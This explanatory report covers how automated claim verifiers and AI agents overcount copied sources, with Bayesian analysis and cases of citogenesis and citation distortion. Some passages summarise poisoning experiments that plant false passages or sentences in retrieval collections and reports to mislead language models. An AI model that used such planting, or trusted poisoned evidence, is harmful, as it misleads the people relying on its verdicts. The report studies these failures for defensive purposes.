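# Confidence laundering and citogenesis in automated claim verification

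## What are confidence laundering and citogenesis?

Confidence laundering and citogenesis are two ways an unsupported statement comes to look well supported. In citogenesis, somebody publishes a statement without a source, other people repeat it, and those repetitions then serve as its sources. In confidence laundering, a claim's apparent support rises without new evidence to explain it. Automated claim verifiers take a factual claim, gather evidence and return a verdict, usually with a confidence score. Both problems affect verifiers because these systems work almost entirely from what other people have already written.

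Suppose a blogger writes that the footbridge in his town, which opened in 1911, was the first welded bridge in the country. He gives no source because he only half remembers the claim from a school trip. Over the next month, a travel site, a local news site, a trivia page and an estate agent each reword the post without linking to it. A reader then asks a claim verifier whether the story is true. It reports that the claim is supported, with five sources in agreement and 96% confidence, although nobody involved has checked the bridge or any record of its construction.

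### What the verifier did

Designs differ, but the usual steps are these, with the footbridge run through them.

1. Split the text into claims. The reader's message calls the bridge pretty and asks whether it was the first welded one. The system drops the opinion and keeps the claim.
2. Retrieve evidence. A web search returns the five pages.
3. Judge support. The system picks out the sentence on each page that bears on the claim and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. All five support it.
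4. Combine the five judgements into one.
5. Report a verdict and a confidence, often with a written justification.

*Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems of this kind and describes another module that can run before retrieval. It searches a database of claims that somebody has already checked, and if it finds a match, the system can reuse the old verdict and skip the remaining steps. This saves work, but if the old verdict relied on counting copies, so does the new one.

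In the footbridge example, the error enters at step 4, where the system counts five statements of one man's memory as five pieces of evidence. The first three steps worked, since the search found relevant pages and each page does state the claim. How visible the error is depends on the system's design. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 studies and found two ways of doing this step. Some systems label each sentence separately and then merge the labels, for instance by weighted voting, so an engineer could point to the line of arithmetic that counts the blog five times. Most give all the selected sentences to a classifier at once, so there is no such line and any counting happens inside the model.

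(How much a second report should add is a matter of probability, and the answer is not always zero: a copyist may have checked.)

The error may not come only from step 4, though. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents read three reports of a false claim. When the reports came from several publishers who all depended on one origin, the agents wrongly treated the claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases. When a single publisher issued all three, they did so in 45 of 60 cases (75%), and repeating one report gave the same rate. The extra publishers therefore made almost no difference. The agents usually accepted a claim as verified on one publisher's word, which puts the fault at step 3, before any reports are combined.

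### Two failures in two places

Citogenesis damages the record that a verifier searches. Suppose an editor adds the footbridge story to an online encyclopedia, a newspaper copies it from there, and the editor then cites the newspaper. The record now holds a false statement with a respectable reference, and later readers, both human and machine, will find it. Confidence laundering happens later, when a system combines its evidence or passes a result from one component to the next.

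Confidence laundering and citogenesis can each occur without the other. The original footbridge case is circular reporting, the wider pattern in which reports that look independent all come from one source, but it is not citogenesis, because the blog never cites the sites that copied it. Laundering requires neither repetition nor citation. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested memory stores, the components that save notes for an AI agent to use later, by feeding them one person's tentative and false remark that a user called Alice was an administrator. Two products that condense their notes recorded the remark as a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

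In the reverse case, a stricter verifier checks the claim from the encyclopedia loop. It detects that the newspaper article was published after the encyclopedia's sentence and cites no other source, so it returns "not enough evidence". The loop still exists, but it has not increased confidence in the claim.

The two failures therefore need different repairs. Counting sources more accurately would not catch a single false page with one plausible footnote. A memory store could still delete the word "perhaps" from a claim even if the web contained no false pages.

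### Where the words come from

The word "citogenesis", a pun on "cytogenesis" (the formation of cells), first appeared in Randall Munroe's xkcd strip *Citogenesis* in November 2011. In the strip, a Wikipedia user adds a claim that Steven Chu, the future US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key for a college project. A rushed writer looks Chu up and repeats the claim in an article. Surprised readers check Wikipedia and flag the sentence for review, but an editor then finds the article and cites it. Other writers now have a real source and repeat the claim.

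Doubters trigger the crucial step here, because nobody would have looked for a reference if nobody had questioned the sentence. In Munroe's closing flow chart, the loop is fed both by careless writers, who take their words from Wikipedia, and by "slightly more careful" writers, who take only facts with a citation. A claim verifier that requires citations but doesn't check where the cited page got its information is like the second group.

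The meaning of "confidence laundering" is less settled. Kelly (2025), in *The Epistemic Suite*, a set of diagnostic checks for people reading AI output, uses the term for turning uncertainty into unwarranted certainty. Readers using the check look for flat assertions and missing hedges where one would expect doubt, and for sources that are absent or irrelevant. The definition does not include repetition, which Kelly addresses in a separate check of the diagnostic method itself, advising that an issue raised by several checks is still one problem.

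Later papers use the term differently. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for what happens when one software component makes an uncertain choice and passes only the choice to the next, so that a near tie looks identical to a certain one. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) uses "confidence" to mean the audience's trust, and "laundering" to mean presenting a weak statistical analysis with professional tables and confidence intervals. *CiteShade* (2026) uses a related term, "citation laundering", for when a model adopts an attacker's answer and credits it to a source that did not influence it.

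Ashton's paper also contains a real example of this, including the repetition. According to a much-quoted statistic, language models are 34% more likely to use words such as "definitely" when they are wrong. Industry reports credit the figure to "MIT research", but Ashton traced it from a 2026 page to a 2025 page that gave no source. Research does document overconfidence in models, so the number was plausible, which probably helped it spread.

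In all of these uses, a claim ends up looking better supported although nobody has learned anything new about it. This report uses "confidence laundering" in that broad sense. The term covers a claim that loses its caveat, and also five pages that repeat a single page, which is a borderline case under Kelly, Shi and Ashton's definitions.

### Support is not truth

A claim verifier mostly determines whether a source supports a sentence, which is different from whether the sentence is true. Zerong and colleagues define claim verification as assessing a claim against the reference documents that come with it, and reserve "fact checking" for systems that must also find the documents. In both cases, the label depends on the documents. If an engineer's survey replaced the five footbridge pages, the correct label might change from "supported" to "refuted" even though the bridge had not changed.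 Some benchmarks use stricter scoring that requires the right label and at least one complete set of evidence sentences, but even this does not test whether the evidence had any basis.

The distinction rarely matters when the record is sound. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) shows what happens when it is not, by planting false passages in a collection of UK building regulations. A language model answered each question from documents fetched from that collection, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A separate model then compared the answers with the passages they cited and gave a confidence for each result.

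One can grade such a confidence score by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The checker got 0.21, which means it was usually more confident about the wrong answers. The planted passages did support those answers, so the checker, which tests only for support, had worked correctly. When a filter first removed every document not on an approved list, the figure rose to 0.58, which is still poor. He tested one system with one answering model, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to building regulations.

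One false sentence in a source can be enough to mislead a language model. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) describes a test in which two language models had to identify who was behind incidents described in cyber-security reports. The experimenters added one sentence to each report, written in matching style, that blamed an invented organisation. One model switched to the false culprit in 73.3% of cases and the other in 95.6%. Their average stated confidence in the false answer was 98.0 and 85.6 out of 100 respectively, indistinguishable from their confidence in the true answer.

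One partial remedy is to measure source quality separately. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) does this for chatbots that search the web, with one score for the credibility of the cited sites and another for whether they support the answer. This is better than a single score, but it would not have helped the reader who asked about the footbridge if the local news site had a good reputation, since reputable outlets also copy claims from other sources.

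### Calibration, provenance and warrant

A verifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the claims to which it gives 90% should be true. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated in its top confidence band, with an average confidence of 94.5 and 94.8% of answers correct. The gap for GPT-5.6-sol is probably somewhat overstated, because Sánchez's audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording.

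Good calibration on one body of documents does not carry over to another. He asked the building-regulations model to rate its own answers from 1 to 5, first on the clean documents and then after planting five false passages per question for 75 of the 150 questions. Answers with the top rating were right 91.4% of the time before and 61.6% after. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy over all the answers, rose from 0.104 to 0.309. The same model was used in both runs, and its ratings did not fall nearly enough to match the drop in accuracy.

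An average can also hide the failure completely. If a verifier gives 95% confidence to each of a thousand claims, and 950 are true, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if 40 of those claims rest on copies of a single page, and only 10 of the 40 are true, the verifier is right 25% of the time on them and about 98% of the time on the rest. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, so finding out how a verifier handles copied sources requires testing it on them specifically.

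A system can repeat the footbridge mistake when it calculates its confidence. A common method is to ask the same model the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. The answers all come from one model, much as the five pages all came from one blog, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds that this method can confidently reproduce a shared error.

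Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which documents or steps it passed through. Sánchez argues that every statement in an AI system's answer should come with a "receipt", a pointer to specific evidence that an outsider can look up and check, rather than a citation the model merely asserts. Receipts would catch an invented reference but not the problem in the footbridge example, because all five pages exist and match the verifier's report. A receipt leads the reader to one of those pages, but the useful information is one step further back, in the root source, the earliest source in the chain. A reader who reached that source, the blog post, would see at once that nothing supported its claim.

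Warrant is whatever justifies believing a claim, as distinct from how confidently anyone states it. When the blogger posted the footbridge story, its warrant was a half-memory of a school trip. A month later the story had five pages and a score of 96%, but its warrant was the same half-memory. Kelly proposes detecting this sort of gap by changing or removing the supporting evidence and checking whether confidence responds as it should. Removing copies, however, should leave confidence unchanged. Deleting the four rewrites doesn't weaken the case for the claim, so a verifier whose confidence drops had been counting them as evidence.

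## How much should repetition raise confidence?

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, settles how much a repeated report is worth, provided one can say how the report came about. It is simplest to use with odds. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1, and a 50% chance is even odds. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

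The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. If the report is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each source backs a true claim 65% of the time and a false one 35% of the time. One supporting report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which raises the claim's probability to 65%. Five sources that reach the same conclusion independently multiply the odds by 1.86 to the fifth power, which is about 22. Odds of 22 to 1 are a probability of about 96%, the figure the verifier reported for the footbridge.

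That figure would have been reasonable if five people had each looked into the bridge and the claim had started at even odds. But few footbridges are the first of anything, so the claim should have started lower. If it had started at 1 in 100, the same five independent reports would have raised its probability to only 18%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only when the reports are independent. In general, the ratio for a second report takes the first as given. It is the chance that the second site would publish the claim if the first had done so and the claim were true, divided by the same chance if the claim were false. A site that copies the first word for word would have done so whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1. The same applies to every further copy, so five verbatim copies of one report leave confidence in the claim at 65%.

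This can hold even when the copying is not automatic. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a follower who repeats only 80% or 40% of somebody's opinions. If the percentage is the same for true and false opinions, it cancels out of the ratio, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

If a marketing firm would have published its story whether or not it was true, the original report has a likelihood ratio of 1, just as the copies do, and the claim stays at 50% however many sites repeat it. A verifier that discounts copies perfectly would still get this wrong if it treated the firm's story as an ordinary 65% report.

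### When nobody knows who copied

A verifier has the five pages but usually no record of how they were written. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) uses a small example to prove that this is an obstacle. Two sources, each right 70% of the time, both support a claim that starts at even odds. If the second copied the first, the right confidence in the claim is 70%, and if they worked independently, it is about 84.5%. The reports look identical in the two cases, so a rule based only on the reports has to give the same answer in both. That answer will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them, even if the rule uses the exact accuracy of each source.

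The verifier can still put a probability on copying, and a little suspicion goes a long way. Return to the five reports that are each right 65% of the time, and suppose there is a one in ten chance that all five sites took their answer from the same source. The right confidence is then 81%, not 96%. Five independent sources of this quality would agree with each other only about 12% of the time, whereas copies always agree, so the agreement itself raises the chance of copying from 10% to 48%. If the chance of copying starts at one half, the right confidence is 68%, barely more than for a single report. (This assumes that a site which disagreed would have turned up in the search too.)

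Comparing the wording of reports can fail to show whether they came from the same source. Bara tested a program that groups reports by how similar their written explanations are and counts each group as one source. In each of 200 test cases, it received four reports that came either from one document or from four. Rewording the explanations changed the program's count by 1.4 groups on average, while going from one document to four changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no change. Someone who copied a report and replaced words with synonyms would probably fool this program. But Bara made the rewording deliberately artificial, so the result does not rule out better ways of inferring copying, which are among the defences.

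### Partly dependent sources

Most real sources fall somewhere between copying and independence. Two journalists may read the same press release and then each phone somebody different. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, this effective number of sources is

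k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the actual number of sources and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. When ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated and the effective number is k. When ρ is 1 every source makes the same error and the effective number is 1.

A measurement example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose several people work out the length of the footbridge from the same old drawing. The drawing is off by about a metre, and each reader adds an unrelated error of about a metre. Statisticians measure such errors by their variance, the average squared error, because the variances of unrelated errors add up. One reading has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging five readings cuts the readers' part to a fifth but leaves the drawing's part unchanged, so the average has a variance of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The five readings are therefore equivalent to 2/1.2, or about 1.67,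 independent readings.

The formula gives the same answer. The correlation ρ is the shared part of the variance, here one half, and 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) is 1.67. More readers help less and less:

| Correlation ρ | 5 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

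The ceiling exists because rereading the drawing can't remove its error. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reader adds a third of a source, and all the readers after the fifth together add at most another third. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly.

The formula is exact only if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with the same spread for every source and the same correlation for every pair. Web pages rarely satisfy the last condition. If four of five pages are copies of the same text and the fifth is independent, the five pages count as two sources, but the formula gives 1.5 when we use the average correlation between pairs, which is 0.6.

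True-or-false claims don't have normally distributed errors either. With five 65% reports and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.67 effective reports, which raises a claim that starts at 50% to 74%. But the right answer depends on how the correlation arose. In the case above, where there is an even chance that all five sites copied one source, it was 68%. If each site instead decides separately whether to copy that source, with a 71% chance that it does, the correlation is still 0.5 but the right answer is 76%. The effective number of sources is therefore a sensible rule of thumb for a claim verifier, but it doesn't replace finding out who copied whom.

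In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give the example of two doctors who agree. The doctors may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or trained in the same way. All three causes can produce the same correlation but have very different effects in other circumstances, so a model has to represent them differently. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts and reports influence which others. Pilditch and colleagues argue that this tool stops working once the sources belong to even a small social network in which they also talk to each other, and that faster computers would not fix the problem.

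Such a diagram cannot contain loops, but it can still represent citogenesis if dates establish the order of events. An encyclopedia's sentence, the newspaper article that copied it, and the later footnote citing the article can then be entered as separate steps.

Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times in six. If they work independently and agree, they are right about 96% of the time. But if their strengths are so different that they never both get the same question wrong, they are right whenever they agree. Real sources never fit this case perfectly, but two newspapers eager to expose each other's mistakes come closer than two that share a news agency.

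### Sixteen agents and one memo

An AI system can now easily produce extra reports by giving the same document to several agents. Bara calls an extra report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the truth beyond what the other reports already contain. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. He also notes that reports derived only from one document cannot together contain more information about the truth than the document does, whether or not the errors are normally distributed.

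Reports after the first can still be useful, because the first reader may have missed something or misread a number. Bara measured how much rereading helps by having a small language model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly and the other two indirectly, for instance as a percentage of the first, so the model needed some arithmetic to estimate the total. Like the drawing of the bridge, the memos were also somewhat inaccurate about the true revenue.

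He then combined the estimates into an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time, and checked how often it did across 300 companies. With one report per memo, the interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 16 reports on one memo, combined as if they were independent, that fell to 40%, and with 32 reports it fell to 26%, because the intervals were much narrower but the estimates were not much more accurate. When he accounted for all 16 reports coming from one memo, the interval contained the true revenue 86% of the time.

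With 16 reports, each on a different memo, both calculations covered the truth 93% of the time, so the number of reports did not cause the problem.

The 86% is still short of 95% because the real model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read the same memo, which matters for anyone who runs one model many times. The correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72, whereas Bara had assumed that the errors were independent. In a simulation where they were independent, the calculation that accounted for origin covered the truth 95% of the time with 16 reports, against 52% for the one that ignored origin. Allowing for the correlation in the real model's errors brought coverage to between 94% and 95% for every number of reports.

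Based on his estimates and the formula, sixteen readings would have been worth about 2.7 independent reports if their mistakes had been unrelated. With the correlation he measured, they were worth about 1.2.

Bara used one small model on one kind of synthetic memo, so other systems will have other correlations. The experiment combined reports using ordinary statistical formulas, so it did not test how language models themselves weigh copied reports. But the same problem can arise with human readers, and without any copying. Barnett describes millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. None of them has copied anybody, but because they all use the same method, their unanimous verdict is 90% likely to be right, the same as one person's.

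### Do followers add anything?

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A newcomer who has heard the guru gains no further evidence from hearing a thousand disciples agree with him. Goldman treats rumours the same way, at least when the hearer knows that everyone passing the rumour on accepted it uncritically. He thinks a second believer can add evidence if she reached the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or if she listened to the first person's reasons, thought of objections and found answers to them.

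Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind these examples is not true in general. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he argues that people usually choose whom to follow. Somebody who repeats a weather forecaster's predictions may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If several sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on him, a stranger has more reason to believe his forecast. On Coady's view, Goldman was wrong to assume that learning about the followers leaves the stranger's probabilities unchanged.

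Suppose a stranger thinks the footbridge blogger is equally likely to be a careful local historian, who is right 80% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. On the blogger's word alone, the stranger should have 65% confidence in the claim, the average of the two. Now a woman who knows the blogger but knows nothing about bridges repeats the story. She would repeat a careful writer 90% of the time and a guesser 30% of the time, so her repetition raises the odds that he is careful to three to one, and the stranger's confidence in the claim should rise to 72.5%.

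Coady is therefore right that a follower with no knowledge of the subject can add something. But even a thousand such followers could not raise confidence in the claim above 80%, because they are vouching for the blogger, who even at his best is right only 80% of the time. Goldman's formula also covers this case. Careful writers are right more often, so the woman is more likely to repeat the blogger when he is right than when he is wrong, and by Goldman's definition she isn't a non-discriminating reflector. The objection does more damage to Goldman's verbal statement of his principle, that one should not be swayed "even a little" by a second opinion that depends wholly on the first.

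The philosopher Jennifer Lackey later went further than Coady. She holds that a dependent opinion adds support whenever the person forms it responsibly, for instance by judging the source's reliability and watching for signs that it is wrong. In her view, someone who merely parrots a source adds no support because they are being irrational, not because they depend on the source.

Barnett answers her with his chicken-sexers, each of whom is perfectly rational even though the extra ones add nothing. He proposes asking instead how predictable the agreement was. If anyone could have known beforehand that the second person was certain to agree with the first, the second opinion adds nothing. In the blogger's case, the stranger could not have known this, because the woman might have decided that the blogger was a guesser. But if the stranger already knows that she has judged the blogger careful,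 her repeating this particular story gives the stranger no further evidence. The evidence was her judgement of the blogger, which would have been just as good if she had never repeated the story.

What to assume about sources one knows nothing about remains a practical problem. Goldman reports that another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested treating experts as independent and counting them unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. The case against Pollock's default is surely stronger for web pages, which can copy each other in seconds. Coady defends going by the numbers only with qualifications, and ends by discussing information cascades, in which people follow those before them and their own knowledge stops reaching others.

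### What is a check worth?

Followers can contribute more if they check the claim itself. Barnett describes a student who copies answers from a neighbour but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting a mistake. Similarly, a news site might repeat the footbridge story only after looking into it. If a true story always passes the check and a false one passes half the time, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and raises the claim's probability from 65% to 79%. This is slightly more than the 77.5% that a wholly independent second report would have produced.

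The value of the repetition depends entirely on the quality of the check:

| Errors each check catches | After one repetition | After four repetitions with separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 74% |
| 25% | 71% | 85% |
| 50% | 79% | 97% |

The figures in the last column hold only if each site has an independent chance of catching the error. If all four sites check the same local history book and the book is wrong, they will all miss the error. Four careful checks against the same book raise confidence no more than one does, so it stays at 79%. The checks must also pass true stories more often than false ones. If an editor drops half of all stories, whether true or false, the ratio is back to 1.

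The table also assumes that one knows about the sites that looked at the story and dropped it, which a web search usually won't show. Suppose a hundred sites read the blog post, and each would repeat a true story 4% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, because its check catches half the errors. If four sites repeat the story, counting only those four gives a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 and a confidence of 97%. A single site is only slightly more likely to skip a false story than a true one (98% against 96%), but the other 96 sites are about seven times more likely to all skip it if it is false. Including them lowers the ratio from 16 to about 2.2 and the confidence to 80%. A verifier that searches for pages about the footbridge will find the four sites but has no way to count the 96.

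## How does a false fact acquire citations?

A reader who finds the footbridge story on five websites can at least notice that none of them gives a source. Citogenesis removes that clue, in four steps:

1. Somebody publishes a statement without a source, often on a page that anyone can edit.
2. A writer elsewhere repeats it and does not say where it came from.
3. Somebody cites the repetition as the source for the original statement.
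4. Readers lose track of which came first, so the original looks like the copy.

The circular sourcing goes unnoticed mainly because the newspaper doesn't credit the encyclopedia in step 2. If it had, anyone checking the newspaper's source would have been led back to the encyclopedia and seen the problem. But newspapers don't print footnotes, and a journalist who needs one fact for half a sentence rarely explains how she found it. Step 4 then follows easily, because many web pages don't show when they last changed. Wikipedia does keep every old version of its articles, so a reader who checks them can work out the order of events there.

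### The Brazilian aardvark

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon that lives in the Americas. He and his brother had seen coatis at Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live in Africa. As a private joke, he added that the coati was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He gave no source, and nobody had used the name online before. When he searched for the name about a year later, he found it on hundreds of websites about coatis.

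On 21 June 2010, several British newspapers reported on exotic animals living wild in the UK, including about ten coatis in Cumbria. *The Independent* gave "Brazilian aardvark" as another name for the coati. The *Daily Express* dropped the word "coati" and reported about ten Brazilian aardvarks in Cumbria. Wikipedia's article later cited a newspaper story of this kind in support of the nickname, making the sourcing circular. The name then appeared in a book from the University of Chicago and, in 2014, in a scholarly volume from Cambridge University Press.

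A claim verifier checking the name at that point would have found an encyclopedia, national newspapers and two academic publishers in agreement, although all of them depended on a teenager's joke. The hundreds of smaller sites would have added to the apparent agreement. Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) points out that whole websites just copy Wikipedia and so look like independent confirmation of its mistakes. The post also describes two Wikipedia editors who tried to verify a different doubtful term. Every use they found elsewhere led back to Wikipedia, and the article on the term was deleted.

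### Citations without a loop

Closed citation loops are hard to form in scholarship because a paper can normally cite only earlier work. However, a claim can still collect citations much faster than evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such claim through the medical literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in these patients' muscle fibres and injures those fibres.

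He searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and identified 242 papers that made statements about the belief, linked by 675 citations. He recorded whether each paper contained experimental data on the question, reviewed other work or described an animal or cell model. He also labelled each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with relevant data. He then used software to identify which papers had become authorities, with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages.

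Four papers with supporting data were among the ten greatest authorities. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of those, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the rest, when a typical biopsy section contains thousands. These ten papers received 214 citations, and 94% went to the four supportive ones. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. The six papers were apparently neglected because of their content rather than their source, since two of them came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

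Greenberg uses *amplification* to mean citing papers that have no data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. A path is a chain of citations from one paper to the next. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, forty paths lead from a paper to an experiment, even though nobody has done a new experiment. Four reviews by a single research group carried 95% of all the paths in the network.

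*Invention* covers several ways of citing a paper for something it doesn't contain. One research team looked for a related protein in five patients and found none in three and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths. In another case, researchers suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited them but stated flatly that the deposits come first. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this idea about timing, but nine of them led to papers that contain no statement about timing. The trained scientists who dropped the "may" in print were laundering confidence in the same way as the memory stores did with the remark about Alice.

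A verifier that compares each sentence with the paper it cites could catch invention. It would miss amplification, because the cited review does state the claim. It would also miss citation bias unless it searched for the papers that nobody had cited.

To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then also became authorities. This shows that the belief's standing in the literature depended on which results people chose to mention. It doesn't show that the belief is false, and Greenberg did no experiments on that question.

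Networks like this one may also understate how much authors copy. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (2026) deals with authors who learn of an original study from a second paper but cite only the original. If ten authors take a result from one review and do this, all ten appear to have read the original study. Any mistake in the review's account of that result then appears in ten papers, each citing the original study directly.

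### A letter of five sentences

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". According to a *BMJ* editorial by Becker, of the Yale University School of Medicine, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had been given narcotics. The patients' stays were brief, so the letter offered no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months for back pain.

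In 2017 a Canadian team led by David Juurlink of the University of Toronto found 608 citations of the letter up to 30 March of that year, with a sizable increase after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. In 439 of them (72%), authors used the letter to support the safety of opioid prescriptions, according to the magazine Inverse. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

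Some authors claimed much more than the letter did. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* quotes one who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". The letter's reputation also grew. According to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, *Scientific American* called the letter an "extensive study" in 1990 and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001.

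Later authors who cited Porter and Jick dropped a condition that the letter's title had already dropped. Anyone who compared the claim "addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids" with that title, whether a hurried doctor or a claim verifier, would have found a near-perfect match. No one had to make up a source, and there was no citation loop, since Porter and Jick did not rely on anyone who later cited them.

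The original finding was also weaker than 608 citations suggest. Juurlink told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were so limited that they could have missed cases of addiction, including any that came to light after patients went home. He and his colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. A citation count can't establish that by itself, because it doesn't show why doctors prescribed opioids. But Juurlink also says that drug manufacturers used the letter to persuade front-line doctors, which would connect the journals to the prescriptions.

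### When all the experiments are real

A false claim can become an accepted fact even if nobody copies anyone and every citation is accurate. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how this happens.

Scientists in the model repeatedly test one claim, and each result either supports it (positive) or doesn't (negative). A false claim still tests positive with probability α, and a true one tests negative with probability β. Journals publish all the positive results but only a fraction of the negative ones. (Only the ratio between the two publication rates matters, so setting the positive rate to 100% doesn't affect the results.) Readers know α and β and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they don't realise that negative results are missing. They accept the claim as fact once their confidence passes an upper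 threshold and discard it if their confidence falls below a lower one.

Suppose α is 5% and β is 40%. To these readers, a published positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05, so it multiplies the odds on the claim by 12. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, so it divides the odds by about 2.4. Now let 100 laboratories test a false claim. On average, 5 get a positive result and 95 get a negative one. If journals publish everything, readers drop the claim. If journals publish all 5 positive results but only 10 negative ones, the odds on the false claim rise about 44-fold. If they publish 20 negative ones, the odds fall by a factor of about 130.

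The break-even point is the fraction of negative results at which an average publication on a false claim moves belief neither way. Setting the model's expected change in belief to zero gives

break-even fraction = α ln[(1 − β)/α] / ((1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β])

where ln is the natural logarithm. For these error rates it comes to 15%. Nissen and colleagues' own figure, for readers who demand 99.9% confidence, is a little higher. They find that a false claim is likely to be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Luck can still carry some false claims over the line when the average push is only slightly against them, so a margin above break-even makes sense.

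Real publication rates can be this low. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. They published another 5 negative trials as though they had been positive. The error rates in those trials may differ from those in the example, but 3 in 24 is 12.5%, which is close to the threshold.

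In the model, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim often fails, because below the break-even point each new publication pushes readers the wrong way on average. With α at 25% and β at 20%, stricter standards actually made the acceptance of false claims more common whenever journals published fewer than about 30% of negative results. Sloppy or selective analysis makes the problem worse by raising the true rate of false positives above the one readers assume. Making negative results easier to publish as a claim came closer to acceptance did help. This may already happen to some extent, because a failed test of a widely believed claim is newsworthy.

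Readers could correct for the missing results if they knew how many there were. Knowing that only 10 in 95 negative results appear, they would multiply the odds that the claim is true by just 2.8 for each published success and divide them by about 10 for each published failure, and the odds of a false claim would fall. But readers seldom know how much they aren't seeing, as with the 96 websites that dropped the footbridge story. In Greenberg's case the negative results had been published, but so few people cited them that a reader who relied on citations would have been little better off than if they hadn't been.

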